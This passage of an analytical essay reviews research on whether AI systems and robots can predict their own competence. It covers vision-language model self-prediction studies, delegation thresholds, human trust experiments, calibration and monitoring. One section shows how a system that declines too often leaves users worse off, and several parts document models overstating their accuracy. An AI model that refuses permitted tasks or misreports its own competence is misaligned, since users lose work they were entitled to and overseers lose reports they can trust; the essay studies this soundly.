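Kim and Moon (2026) tested this in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* with 27 open models, which anyone can download, and six proprietary ones. All of them take both images and text. The proprietary models were the older GPT-5-mini and five that are newer than any model in the coding experiments: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

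The researchers grouped 12,855 questions into 13 kinds of task, such as counting objects, reading text and solving maths problems with diagrams. Before a model answered any questions, the researchers described one kind of task to it, showed it two examples and asked what percentage of 100 new questions it would get right. They scored these predictions for the 11 kinds of task that gave reliable results. They excluded one open model because it often failed to reply in the required format, which left 26 models.

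Of these, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the open models predicted 84% and achieved 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. This may be because they learned what to expect partly from text about older, weaker models. Models are therefore not always overconfident, at least when they predict their accuracy on a whole kind of visual task.

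A model's average prediction can be accurate even when its predictions for particular tasks are far off. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%, but it predicted its lowest accuracy for finding small details in large images, where it was right 94% of the time.

Kim and Moon tested whether the models knew which kinds of task were harder for them. They compared pairs drawn from the seven kinds on which the models' relative strengths were most consistent, giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in accuracy. The open models' predictions identified the harder task 52% of the time. The average accuracy of the other open models identified it 94% of the time, better than any open model's own predictions. The models' score rose to between 58% and 68% with other sets of examples, so the 52% depends partly on the examples. When Kim and Moon asked a model directly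 which of two tasks it would do better on, it chose correctly only 42% of the time.

Like an assessor, the other models' average requires a record of test results, so it is unavailable without one and may be unnecessary if the model itself can be tested. The comparison still shows how well a model could predict its own success by knowing only which tasks are hard in general. The models seem to have some of this knowledge but do not apply it to themselves. Their answers about "a typical vision-language model" predicted their own difficulties better than their answers about themselves did, identifying the harder task 59% of the time.

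Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model to do better than the average of the open models, with 85% against 70%. But when asked directly which of two tasks it would do better on, it was right only 49% of the time.

The predictions were also poor for damaged or crowded images. All the open models underestimated how much their accuracy would fall as the number of objects to count increased, and 22 of 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. For blurred images, most predicted too large a fall. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted the effects of blur and similar damage much better than the open models.

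### Separating self-knowledge from general difficulty

For each model, Kim and Moon draw a straight line that predicts its accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average accuracy. The distance from the line shows where the model is unusually strong or weak. They draw a second line for the model's stated predictions in the same way:

$$y_a=\alpha+\beta R_a+e_a,\qquad p_a=\alpha'+\beta' R_a+d_a$$

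Here *y* is the model's accuracy on task *a*, *p* is its prediction, and *R* is the other models' average accuracy. The score is a partial correlation, calculated as the correlation between the distances *e* and *d* across the 11 kinds of task. Predictions that follow only general difficulty score zero, as do predictions that are too high by the same amount on every task.

For reading text, GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical open model, had an accuracy 6 points above the first line and a prediction 13 points above the second. Both distances are positive, which raises the correlation. For finding small details in large images, its accuracy was 8 points above the first line but its prediction was 4 points below the second, which lowers the correlation. Across all 11 kinds of task, the correlation was 0.33.

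The open models averaged only 0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.28). As a control, the researchers replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves. These scored −0.01. The difference of 0.13 is in the direction self-knowledge would produce, but its interval just includes zero.

Differences between tasks account for 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy, and differences in the models' overall ability account for 36%. The remaining 20% reflects the strengths and weaknesses of particular models, plus a little random error. Because this last share is small, other models' results are a good guide to how a particular model will perform.

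Most of these results come from models with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Kim and Moon repeated the tests on two open models with reasoning turned on. Qwen3.8-27B's average prediction fell from 91% to 85%, close to its actual 87%, but it still identified the harder of two tasks only 56% of the time. Gemma-4-31B did so 78% of the time, up from 64% but still below the 89% from the other models' average. Two models are too few to show how reasoning affects self-prediction in general.

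### What the models learned from their results

Kim and Moon also tested whether past results can correct the predictions. They showed each open model up to 15 of its earlier answers to the same kind of question, marked right or wrong. The average error of its predictions fell from 22 to 12 points. Without the marks, it fell only to 19. Repeating the success rate in the record would have given an error of about 9 points, so the models did not make full use of what they were shown. When the researchers presented a model with another model's results as its own, its predictions moved towards those results.

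The researchers then trained three open models to predict their accuracy on some kinds of task and tested them on others. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points on average. Afterwards, their average error in either direction was at most about 2 points. They improved by learning their own overall success rates. When the researchers trained a model on another model's results instead, its predictions moved towards the other model's success rate.

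Training did not teach the models which new tasks would be hard for them. They correctly picked the harder of two unfamiliar kinds of task in 48% to 68% of cases, while predictions based on the other models' average were correct in at least 94%. Training on a model's own results did not reliably reveal more about its particular weaknesses than training on another model's results.

The predictions did become more useful for deciding which work to pass to a stronger system. The researchers scored this decision from −1 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best, with 0 for a random order. The three models' average score rose from 0.10 to 0.59 when they trained on their own results and to 0.49 when they trained on another model's, so most of the improvement did not require self-knowledge.

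### Information in answer probabilities

Information about a model's particular weaknesses becomes available once it starts answering questions. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. Kim and Moon averaged these probabilities over the model's answers to five questions of each kind, without needing to know whether the answers were correct.

The partial correlation between these answer probabilities and accuracy was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the stated predictions, and it was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models. Using all the questions raised the correlation to 0.36. Other models' answer probabilities for the same questions had a partial correlation of about zero, so differences in question difficulty alone do not explain the result.

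These probabilities are available for only two of the proprietary models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. With all the questions, the probabilities scored 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra, while the models' stated predictions scored −0.03 and −0.45. GPT-6.1 Terra's stated predictions therefore tended to be too low where it was unusually strong and too high where it was unusually weak.

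The stated predictions may lack this information because the model has not yet tried to solve the questions. When it has to read a blurred label, several readings may seem possible, and it spreads its probability over them. A description of the task with two examples gives it much less evidence of whether it will succeed. In three open models, the researchers also looked for the information in the internal activity just before the model stated its prediction. They found none that was specific to the model, but they had little data for this test.

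Starting to solve the questions does not enable a model to put the information into words. When the researchers asked the models right after each answer how likely it was to be correct, the ratings had a partial correlation of only 0.13. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B to predict its accuracy after seeing five of its own ungraded answers. The training improved its predictions on damaged images but not on new kinds of task, and a different model trained to read the same answers predicted Qwen's accuracy about as well.

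Answer probabilities also have little practical use so far. On the −1 to 1 scale for passing work to a stronger system, they scored 0.11 with five questions per task and 0.22 with all the questions, while the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. Answer probabilities are better at showing how a model differs from other models than at showing which tasks are hardest for it, because a task's difficulty for one model depends mostly on how hard it is for every model.

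## How people rely on a system that reports its competence

Someone who receives a competency statement still has to decide whether to let the system act alone, supervise it, or do the task themselves. The best choice depends on how likely the system is to succeed and how much success and failure matter to that person, so the same report can justify different decisions by different people.

### The delegation threshold

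Suppose a success brings a gain *G* and a failure causes a loss *L*, both compared with leaving the task undone. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, delegating the task is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

At equal stakes the threshold is 50%. If a failure costs nine times as much as a success brings, it is 90%.

An inaccurate report leads to the wrong decision when the stated and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for its finished patches averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches passed the tests. If *G* and *L* are both 1, someone who relied on these forecasts would expect to gain 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 per task but would lose an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

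The same error would do no harm if a failure lost only a tenth of what a success gains. The threshold would then be 9%, and delegating would be right at either success rate. The error would also do no harm if a failure lost nine times what a success gains, because neither rate would justify delegating.

Often the person could do the task instead. If their own work is worth *V* on average, after subtracting the effort, the system has to beat *V* rather than zero, and the threshold rises to (*V* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). Supervision lies in between. Suppose it costs *c* in attention per task and prevents a share *d* of the losses from failure. A supervised task is then worth

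$$pG-(1-p)(1-d)L-c$$

Supervising the system is better than leaving it alone when the expected loss that supervision prevents, *d*(1 − *p*)*L*, exceeds the effort of supervising, *c*. Suppose success is worth 1, failure loses 4, doing the task oneself is worth 0.4, and supervision reduces the payoff by 0.2 but prevents three-quarters of the losses. The person should then do the task themselves if the system's chance of success is below 80%, supervise it between 80% and 93%, and leave it alone above 93%.

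People may not supervise as well as this assumes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people supervised a robot as it picked up and placed objects in 3,840 trials. They were more likely to withhold necessary corrections when the robot was less competent, and to make unnecessary ones when it was more competent. Each condition had only ten people, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, supervision prevents the smallest share of failures in the robots that fail most. In the example above, supervision would be the wrong choice at every probability if the supervisor prevented only a quarter of the losses.

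### When a system declines

A system can also apply the threshold itself and abstain from any task on which its chance of success is too low. Abstention is worth zero if the task stays undone, or *V* if a person takes over.

Declining too often leaves users worse off. Suppose a system faces 100 tasks, with a 90% chance of success on half of them and a 60% chance on the rest. If a user gains 1 from each success and loses 1 from each failure, both kinds are worth attempting, for an expected total of 40 + 10 = 50. If the system declines every task below 80%, the expected total falls to 40. But for a user who loses 4 from each failure, attempting the harder tasks would bring an expected loss of 50, which the same policy avoids. If the system reports its probability of success instead of declining at a fixed threshold, each user can apply their own.

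The person who takes over may also have other work. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes an experiment in which a robot collects items from grocery shelves and can try alone or ask for help. If it asks, its supervisor has to fetch the item remotely with a joystick while also tracking targets in a separate task. A needless request therefore adds to the supervisor's work and may make them miss targets.

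How much abstention can achieve depends on discrimination. If a system's AUROC is near 0.5, making it more cautious mostly makes it do less.

### Judging a machine from a few examples

When a system doesn't report its competence, people must infer what it can do from what they have seen it do. People judge machines less reliably this way than they judge other people.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people what a model had got right or wrong and asked where else it would succeed. They collected 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements followed consistent patterns, which software could predict from the text of the questions. The researchers then compared the judgements with the performance of real models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than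 weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

A model that gets more tasks right overall can still leave its user worse off. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks look easy. An older model gets 39 of those and 21 of the others right, 60 in total. A newer one gets 36 of the easy-looking tasks and 49 of the others right, 85 in total. A user who gains 1 from each success and loses 19 from each failure needs a 95% chance of success to break even, so they delegate only the tasks that look easy. With the older model, they gain 39 − 19 = 20. With the newer one, they lose 40, because it fails four of those tasks and 36 − (4 × 19) = −40.

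The result concerns models of GPT-4's generation. Current models may fail less often on questions that look easy, but a higher average score would not show that they do. A competency statement would help most on tasks where users' expectations are wrong. Those expectations follow regular patterns, which suggests that developers could find such tasks in advance.

### Robots that report before they start

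Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested the FaMSeC outcome indicator on 155 people recruited online. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid 31 squares wide and 8 high, most of which was dark until the robot explored it. Participants could steer, switch to automatic control, or abort the mission at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot off course under automatic control.

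The robot simulated each route 100 times beforehand and turned the results into a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with labels from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these reports, while others saw reports with labels picked at random. Everyone also completed tasks without any report. The robot drove well for some participants and made half of its moves at random for others.

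Under the payment scheme, participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for hitting a crater, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. Compared with aborting, reaching the goal on automatic control left them 3 points better off, and hitting a crater left them 2 points worse off. Continuing on automatic control was therefore worthwhile if the chance of success exceeded 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. Thirty manual moves, enough to cross the grid, would lose as many points as aborting, so steering by hand was worthwhile only through short dangerous stretches.

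Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no reports. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report its size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic for 904 tasks implies about 0.15, which is small. Participants also aborted more often when they saw a report. Aborting a run that would have failed saved 2 points, but aborting one that would have succeeded lost 3, so the extra aborts raised scores only if more than 60% of the abandoned runs would have failed. The comparison also left out the random labels, so some of the drop in failures could be due to caution that any label would have caused.

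To measure reliance, the researchers compared how many moves each side made:

$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{a_{\text{robot}}-a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}}+a_{\text{participant}}}$$

where *a* is the number of moves. The value is 1 if the robot drove the whole way and −1 if the participant did. Participants left more of the driving to the robot when it reported good or very good confidence than when it reported bad or very bad confidence. They also tended to follow the reports when the labels were random. The reports therefore changed behaviour, but participants did not reliably notice when they were worthless.

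Informed reports hardly changed participants' stated trust in the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). Both ratings were about one standard deviation higher when the robot drove well. In a related online study, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), the same researchers gave operators a report of the robot's proficiency relative to their expectations. They found increased trust, better performance and more informed choices between manual and automatic control.

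### What users infer from a language model's answer

A language model usually gives its user an answer and some reasons, but not the probability that the answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much information this omits by comparing models' confidence with people's estimates. It took a model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned internally, either to the possible answers or to its own answer being true. Participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The whole study had 301 participants and used three models that are now old.

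| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while users did only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, users were strongly overconfident in the models. Users who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than other users.

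In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models state their confidence in words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Users responded to these words as intended. Longer explanations also raised users' estimates, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence, which is not a reliable difference.

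The longer text could contain false reasons too. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A developer who adds doubt to an answer this way may also add an unfaithful explanation of the doubt.

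The researchers then estimated the effect of wording that always matched the model's internal confidence by reanalyzing only the existing responses in which the two happened to match. In these, participants' estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, however, since recognizing a doubtful answer helps little without a better alternative. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

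### Why better-calibrated reliance may not improve decisions

The delegation rule explains this result. Suppose a person can either accept a system's answer, which is right with probability *p*, or give their own, which is right with probability *h*. If the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one are the same whoever gives it, the person should accept the system's answer whenever *p* is greater than *h*. A confidence score can improve the decision only if *p* is below *h* in some cases and the score helps to identify them.

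In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), such cases were scarce. The researchers had 72 people predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each participant could keep it or switch to a model's. Some also saw a confidence score in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

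Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched to the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, and there was little difference below that. Those who didn't see scores switched about equally often at every level of confidence. Scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the model's prediction. This is the calibrated trust that DARPA hoped for, at least in behaviour, but it did not make the final predictions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was on average more accurate at every level of confidence, and the cases that were difficult for it were also difficult for people.

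Zhang and colleagues then tested a chart showing how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. The chart did not improve accuracy or help people judge when to rely on the prediction, but only nine people saw it, so the study could have missed a useful effect. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives stronger reason to doubt that explanations help. It used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

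*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

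In one study, for example, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same study's bird classification task, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These results did not differ significantly between experiments that showed confidence scores or explanations and those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should put less effort into both. That goes further than the evidence allows, because the experiments also differed in many other ways and their results varied enormously. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided a task beforehand, giving some parts to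 people and others to the AI. Their average result was positive but very uncertain (*g* = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87). The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about statements that help someone decide in advance which tasks to delegate.

Accurate confidence scores may lead to worse decisions than inflated ones. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This can happen when a system is more accurate than its users but they reject its answers too often, because inflated confidence leads them to accept more of those answers. It would do harm where the person is more accurate than the system.

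### Timing, wording and conditions

A report made before a task gave Conlon and colleagues' participants time to change who was driving, but it can go out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a later paper from the same research programme, describes a robot that updates its report when something unexpected happens. The robot's model predicts its position and other measurements at each moment. The software compares what the robot observes, *e*, with these predictions by calculating a surprise index:

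$$SI(e)=\sum_{x:\,\pi(x)<\pi(e)}\pi(x)$$

where *π* is the probability under the model. The index adds up the probabilities of everything less likely than what happened, so a low value means a big surprise. If four possible positions have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, observing the 30% position gives an index of 10%, and observing the 9% position gives 1%. When the index falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the robot runs its simulations again and issues a new report. This is a working version of the model-validity check that FaMSeC previously lacked.

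The researchers tested the method on a real robot by putting a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, its position no longer matched the predictions, and it reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor steered it around the box, and it then reported "very good confidence" and drove on alone. The paper's first author was the supervisor in all ten runs, so they show that the method works but not how other people would respond. The robot also recognised the box by special tags, and an obstacle its camera could not interpret would make the new forecast unreliable. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a live study of such updates with 21 participants, but gives no results.

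Labels, frequencies and phrases such as "I am not sure" all changed what people did or believed. None of these experiments compared the formats with each other, so they don't show which is best. One reason to prefer numbers is that a user who needs a 90% chance of success cannot tell whether "good confidence" is enough, especially since the FaMSeC label also depends on the size of the possible gains and losses.

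Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested what a robot should tell people about its competence. They recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the rest 16 household tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bottle of tea in a refrigerator. Before watching a video of each attempt, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, its past success rate on a similar task, and a past failure on that similar task. The "estimates" were measured results for the task, so they were more accurate than a real robot's estimates would be.

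Only the estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved predictions. Participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time, while always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time, the robots' average success rate. This comparison is unfair to the participants, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions instead of asking for them. They counted agreement with "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task" as predicting success and every other answer, including a neutral one, as predicting failure, even though someone who is unsure about a robot with a 60% success rate is not predicting that it will fail.

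Knowing about the robot's past success on a similar task made participants feel better informed, and a high success rate made them more comfortable with the robot, but the information did not improve their predictions. Nineteen participants said its usefulness depended on how similar the tasks were. Stating the conditions behind a success rate would let users judge that similarity themselves, though the study did not test whether they would judge it well.

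Descriptions of failures did not improve predictions or make people more comfortable either, yet most participants found them useful. The threshold may explain this, since a success rate informs the user about *p*, while a description of how the robot fails informs them about *L*. A robot that stops halfway with a vase in its gripper does less damage than one that drops it, even if both fail equally often. When participants reported the most confidence in a robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. That is enough if the loss from a failure is at most three times the gain from a success, but not for a valuable vase. In a smaller study with a real robot that put soup cans on a shelf, one of the 14 participants worried that a dropped can could damage a ceramic floor.

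## Whether trust requires competency awareness

The experiments with users show that reports of competence can help people decide when to rely on a system. DARPA made the stronger claim that trust depends on such reports. "Trust" here has to mean calibrated trust, reliance that matches what the system can do, since people plainly do rely on systems that report nothing. The argument for DARPA's claim has four steps:

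1. To delegate a task well, a person has to know whether the system will succeed in the situation at hand.
2. Nobody can test a system in every situation beforehand.
3. People cannot work out what a machine can do from seeing it succeed a few times, as they can with one another.
4. The system therefore has to supply the information itself.

### Testing the steps

Information about the current situation is worth having only if it could change the decision. The image classifier from the first section labels 94% of 900 daytime images and 54% of 100 night images correctly. If a correct label gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, a user should rely on the classifier only when its chance of being right is above 80%. Relying on it for every image gains 900 − 400 = 500, while relying on it only during the day gains 846 − 216 = 630. If a wrong label loses only 1, the threshold falls to 50%. The classifier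 exceeds that even at night, so the user can ignore the time of day.

Nobody can test every situation. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 attempts in a row without a failure. Doing this for all 1,024 combinations of ten conditions would take more than 300,000 attempts. Testers can skip most of the combinations if the effects of the conditions add up. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) found that the effects of two problems with training data, too few examples and wrong labels, roughly added up. The effects of rain and darkness may not, and testers cannot include a condition that nobody has thought of.

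The claim about human intuition comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Israelsen and colleagues quote from a 2023 interview. He said that when we see a person do something, we can quickly judge what else they can do, but that this reasoning fails with AI. Vafa and colleagues' results support him, since people's expectations led them to give capable language models questions that the models got wrong. However, Brooks was describing quick judgements from a few examples, and an engineer with thousands of test results and a good description of the tasks can do much better, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their demand levels.

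The conclusion does not follow from the other steps. Even if nobody can test everything and intuition is misleading, the information could come from a source other than the system. For example, the user of the image classifier needs to know whether it is night, and can find out by looking out of the window. To reach the conclusion, one would have to show that the system has information that its developers, its users and other software cannot get in time.

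### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

A long record of success might make any report from the system unnecessary. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody can fully explain its effect. He argues that the results of rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* defends the opposite view, that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of AI they cannot understand, but calls this argument the best objection to its position.

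Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a philosophical defence of the same idea for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. They build on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. According to their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even without being able to follow how it reached the result. They name four grounds for considering a simulation reliable:

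- checks of the program against the underlying mathematics and of its results against measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

None of these requires the simulation to report on itself.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and insists that reliability requires more than a high score. One of his examples is a neural network that sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. When its developers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the network's output still doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because the method has no basis in what researchers know about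 crime.

The main weakness of a record is that it covers only conditions like those it came from. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had been successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched the judgement of local doctors. This is weak evidence of a fall in accuracy, since the doctors could have been wrong and, as Durán notes, IBM reportedly exaggerated its claims for the system. Even so, a South Korean hospital could not simply have relied on the American record.

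*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides of whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. One reply to the comparison with medicines is that researchers often expect the effects measured in a drug trial to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a machine-learning model may perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* considers radiography machines a better comparison than drugs. Only specialists may operate them, because users of a complex device need some understanding of it to control the ways it can fail.

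A good record is not enough to use lithium safely, because the effective dose is close to the toxic one. Doctors regularly measure the level in each patient's blood. They do not need to know how lithium works, but they do need this information about the patient. London's argument is therefore a good reason not to demand an explanation before using a system, but it does not remove the need for information about the case at hand. That information can come from a source other than the system, such as the blood test for lithium.

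### Forecasts from outside the system

Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act require the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which known or foreseeable circumstances may affect its accuracy. They do not require the system to estimate its chance of success in each case. The provider's duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

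A provider can use the instructions to warn users about darkness, much as a drug company lists the patients who should not take a medicine. But the provider cannot tell users whether the road is dark enough on a given night for the warning to apply. Someone or something has to judge that at the time, and a separate monitor could do it.

Shakhovska and colleagues give an example in which an outside measurement worked much better than a system's own confidence. They trained two classifiers to predict which Reddit posts about the climate would be popular, one from the text and one from data about the author and community, and combined their predictions. When they degraded the text input, the text classifier remained confident when it was wrong, so giving more weight to the more confident classifier was no better than a plain average. Both methods had an error rate of 45%. Also accounting for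 how far each input had drifted from normal reduced the error rate to 31%.

They also built a monitor that estimates the risk of error without knowing the correct answers. It combines the drift of the inputs, changes in which features the model relies on, and the uncertainty of the predictions. On Telegram messages from later months than the training data, answering only the 70% of cases with the lowest estimated risk reduced the error rate from 29% to 23%, a useful but modest gain. An outside monitor cannot help when there is no adequate classifier to fall back on. In a test on a Ukrainian news channel, no way of weighting the classifiers helped when the text input failed, because the other classifier was too weak.

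Defenders of competency awareness can reply that some information exists only inside the system. Kim and Moon provide some evidence for this, having found signs of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses in the probabilities it assigns to its answers. But the models' stated predictions mostly left this information out, and the researchers got it directly from the probabilities. Such information is therefore a reason to give a monitor access to it. It is also a reason for self-reports if outsiders have no access, as with many commercial models, or if sending the data elsewhere would take too long.

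The forecasts that Israelsen and colleagues call self-assessment do not have to come from the system itself either. In a further experiment, 255 people decided whether to approve deliveries by the simulated doughnut truck, and those who saw reports based on both working indicators made significantly better decisions. The truck calculates these indicators by simulating trips, but any computer with a copy of its planner and its model of the task could do the same.

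The dispute also depends on what counts as the system. BAE Systems developed MindfuL as competency awareness, although it is separate software that monitors an obstacle detector. Whether the car is reporting on itself therefore depends on whether the monitor counts as part of the car, but the user sees the same screen either way. The defensible conclusion is that calibrated trust in varied conditions requires a source of information about the present case. Whether that source should be the system, a monitor or a person depends on which of them has the information and can deliver it in time.

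### Who checks the self-report

An agent's report on its own competence also needs checking. Israelsen and colleagues compare overconfident machines to people who show the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overestimate their ability, partly because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. Their framework partly guards against this, because a low score for solver quality casts doubt on the outcome forecast, and a person sets the standard of success, so the agent cannot lower it. But the indicators still draw mostly on the agent's own model of the task, so Israelsen and colleagues also want people to check the forecasts against actual results.

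Like any other record, these checks cover only the situations that were tested. Suppose testers find that a car's forecasts are accurate in 50 kinds of situation, and the car then forecasts a 95% chance of success in a new kind. The tests don't show whether that forecast is accurate. Another program could be added to predict this, but someone would have to check that program in the new situation too, and so on.

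Durán and Formanek face the same regress. They say that a researcher who relies on a check must have reasons to think the check is reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated needs random starting positions, so nobody should trust its results if the random-number generator is faulty. They write that they cannot say where this chain ends. Traditional reliabilism avoids the problem by requiring only that a process be reliable, not that anyone know it is. That may settle whether a belief is justified, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to get into the car.

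Testers can make progress if a system's forecasts of its own performance hold up better in new conditions than the performance does. A self-driving car may drive badly in every kind of fog and still forecast correctly that it will. To test this, testers can leave entire kinds of condition out of development and then compare the forecasts with the results under those conditions. If the forecasts were accurate enough in all of 59 such conditions, and these were a random sample of the conditions the car will meet, testers could be 95% confident that the forecasts would fail in fewer than 5% of conditions. They would no longer have to assume that a new condition resembles the test drives, only that it differs from the known conditions no more than those 59 did, though no test can guarantee even that.

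An independent monitor also helps. If a car fails in 10% of new situations and the monitor misses 10% of those failures, only 1% of new situations lead to an undetected failure. But if the monitor uses the same camera as the car, mud on the lens could both cause a failure and hide it from the monitor, and the rate of undetected failures could be as high as 10%.

One can stop asking for further checks when the remaining risk is acceptable. Reducing the loss from a failure makes that level of risk easier to reach. If the car can nearly always pull over safely, the threshold for delegating is low, and even a badly inflated forecast will rarely lead to the wrong decision.

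The regress applies equally to outside monitors and records of reliability, so it is no reason to prefer them to self-reports. But it does weaken the original argument for self-reports, because DARPA wanted them partly to make up for testing that cannot cover every situation, and tests of the self-reports have the same limit.

### Whether prediction is enough without explanation

DARPA wanted systems to recognise unfamiliar conditions, explain their strategies and predict their performance. The delegation threshold uses only the probability of success and the size of the gains and losses, so someone deciding whether to delegate a single task doesn't need an explanation if the forecast is accurate. Recognising unfamiliar conditions matters because it shows when the forecast may be inaccurate. Israelsen and colleagues' framework accordingly estimates whether an agent will succeed, and is not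 designed to explain the agent's actions.

An explanation can show whether a forecast will remain accurate after something changes. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in which researchers had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The rule fitted the records because hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care. An assessor trained on the same records would not have flagged the predictions. But a hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have removed the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers could see the danger because they could read this particular model's rules.

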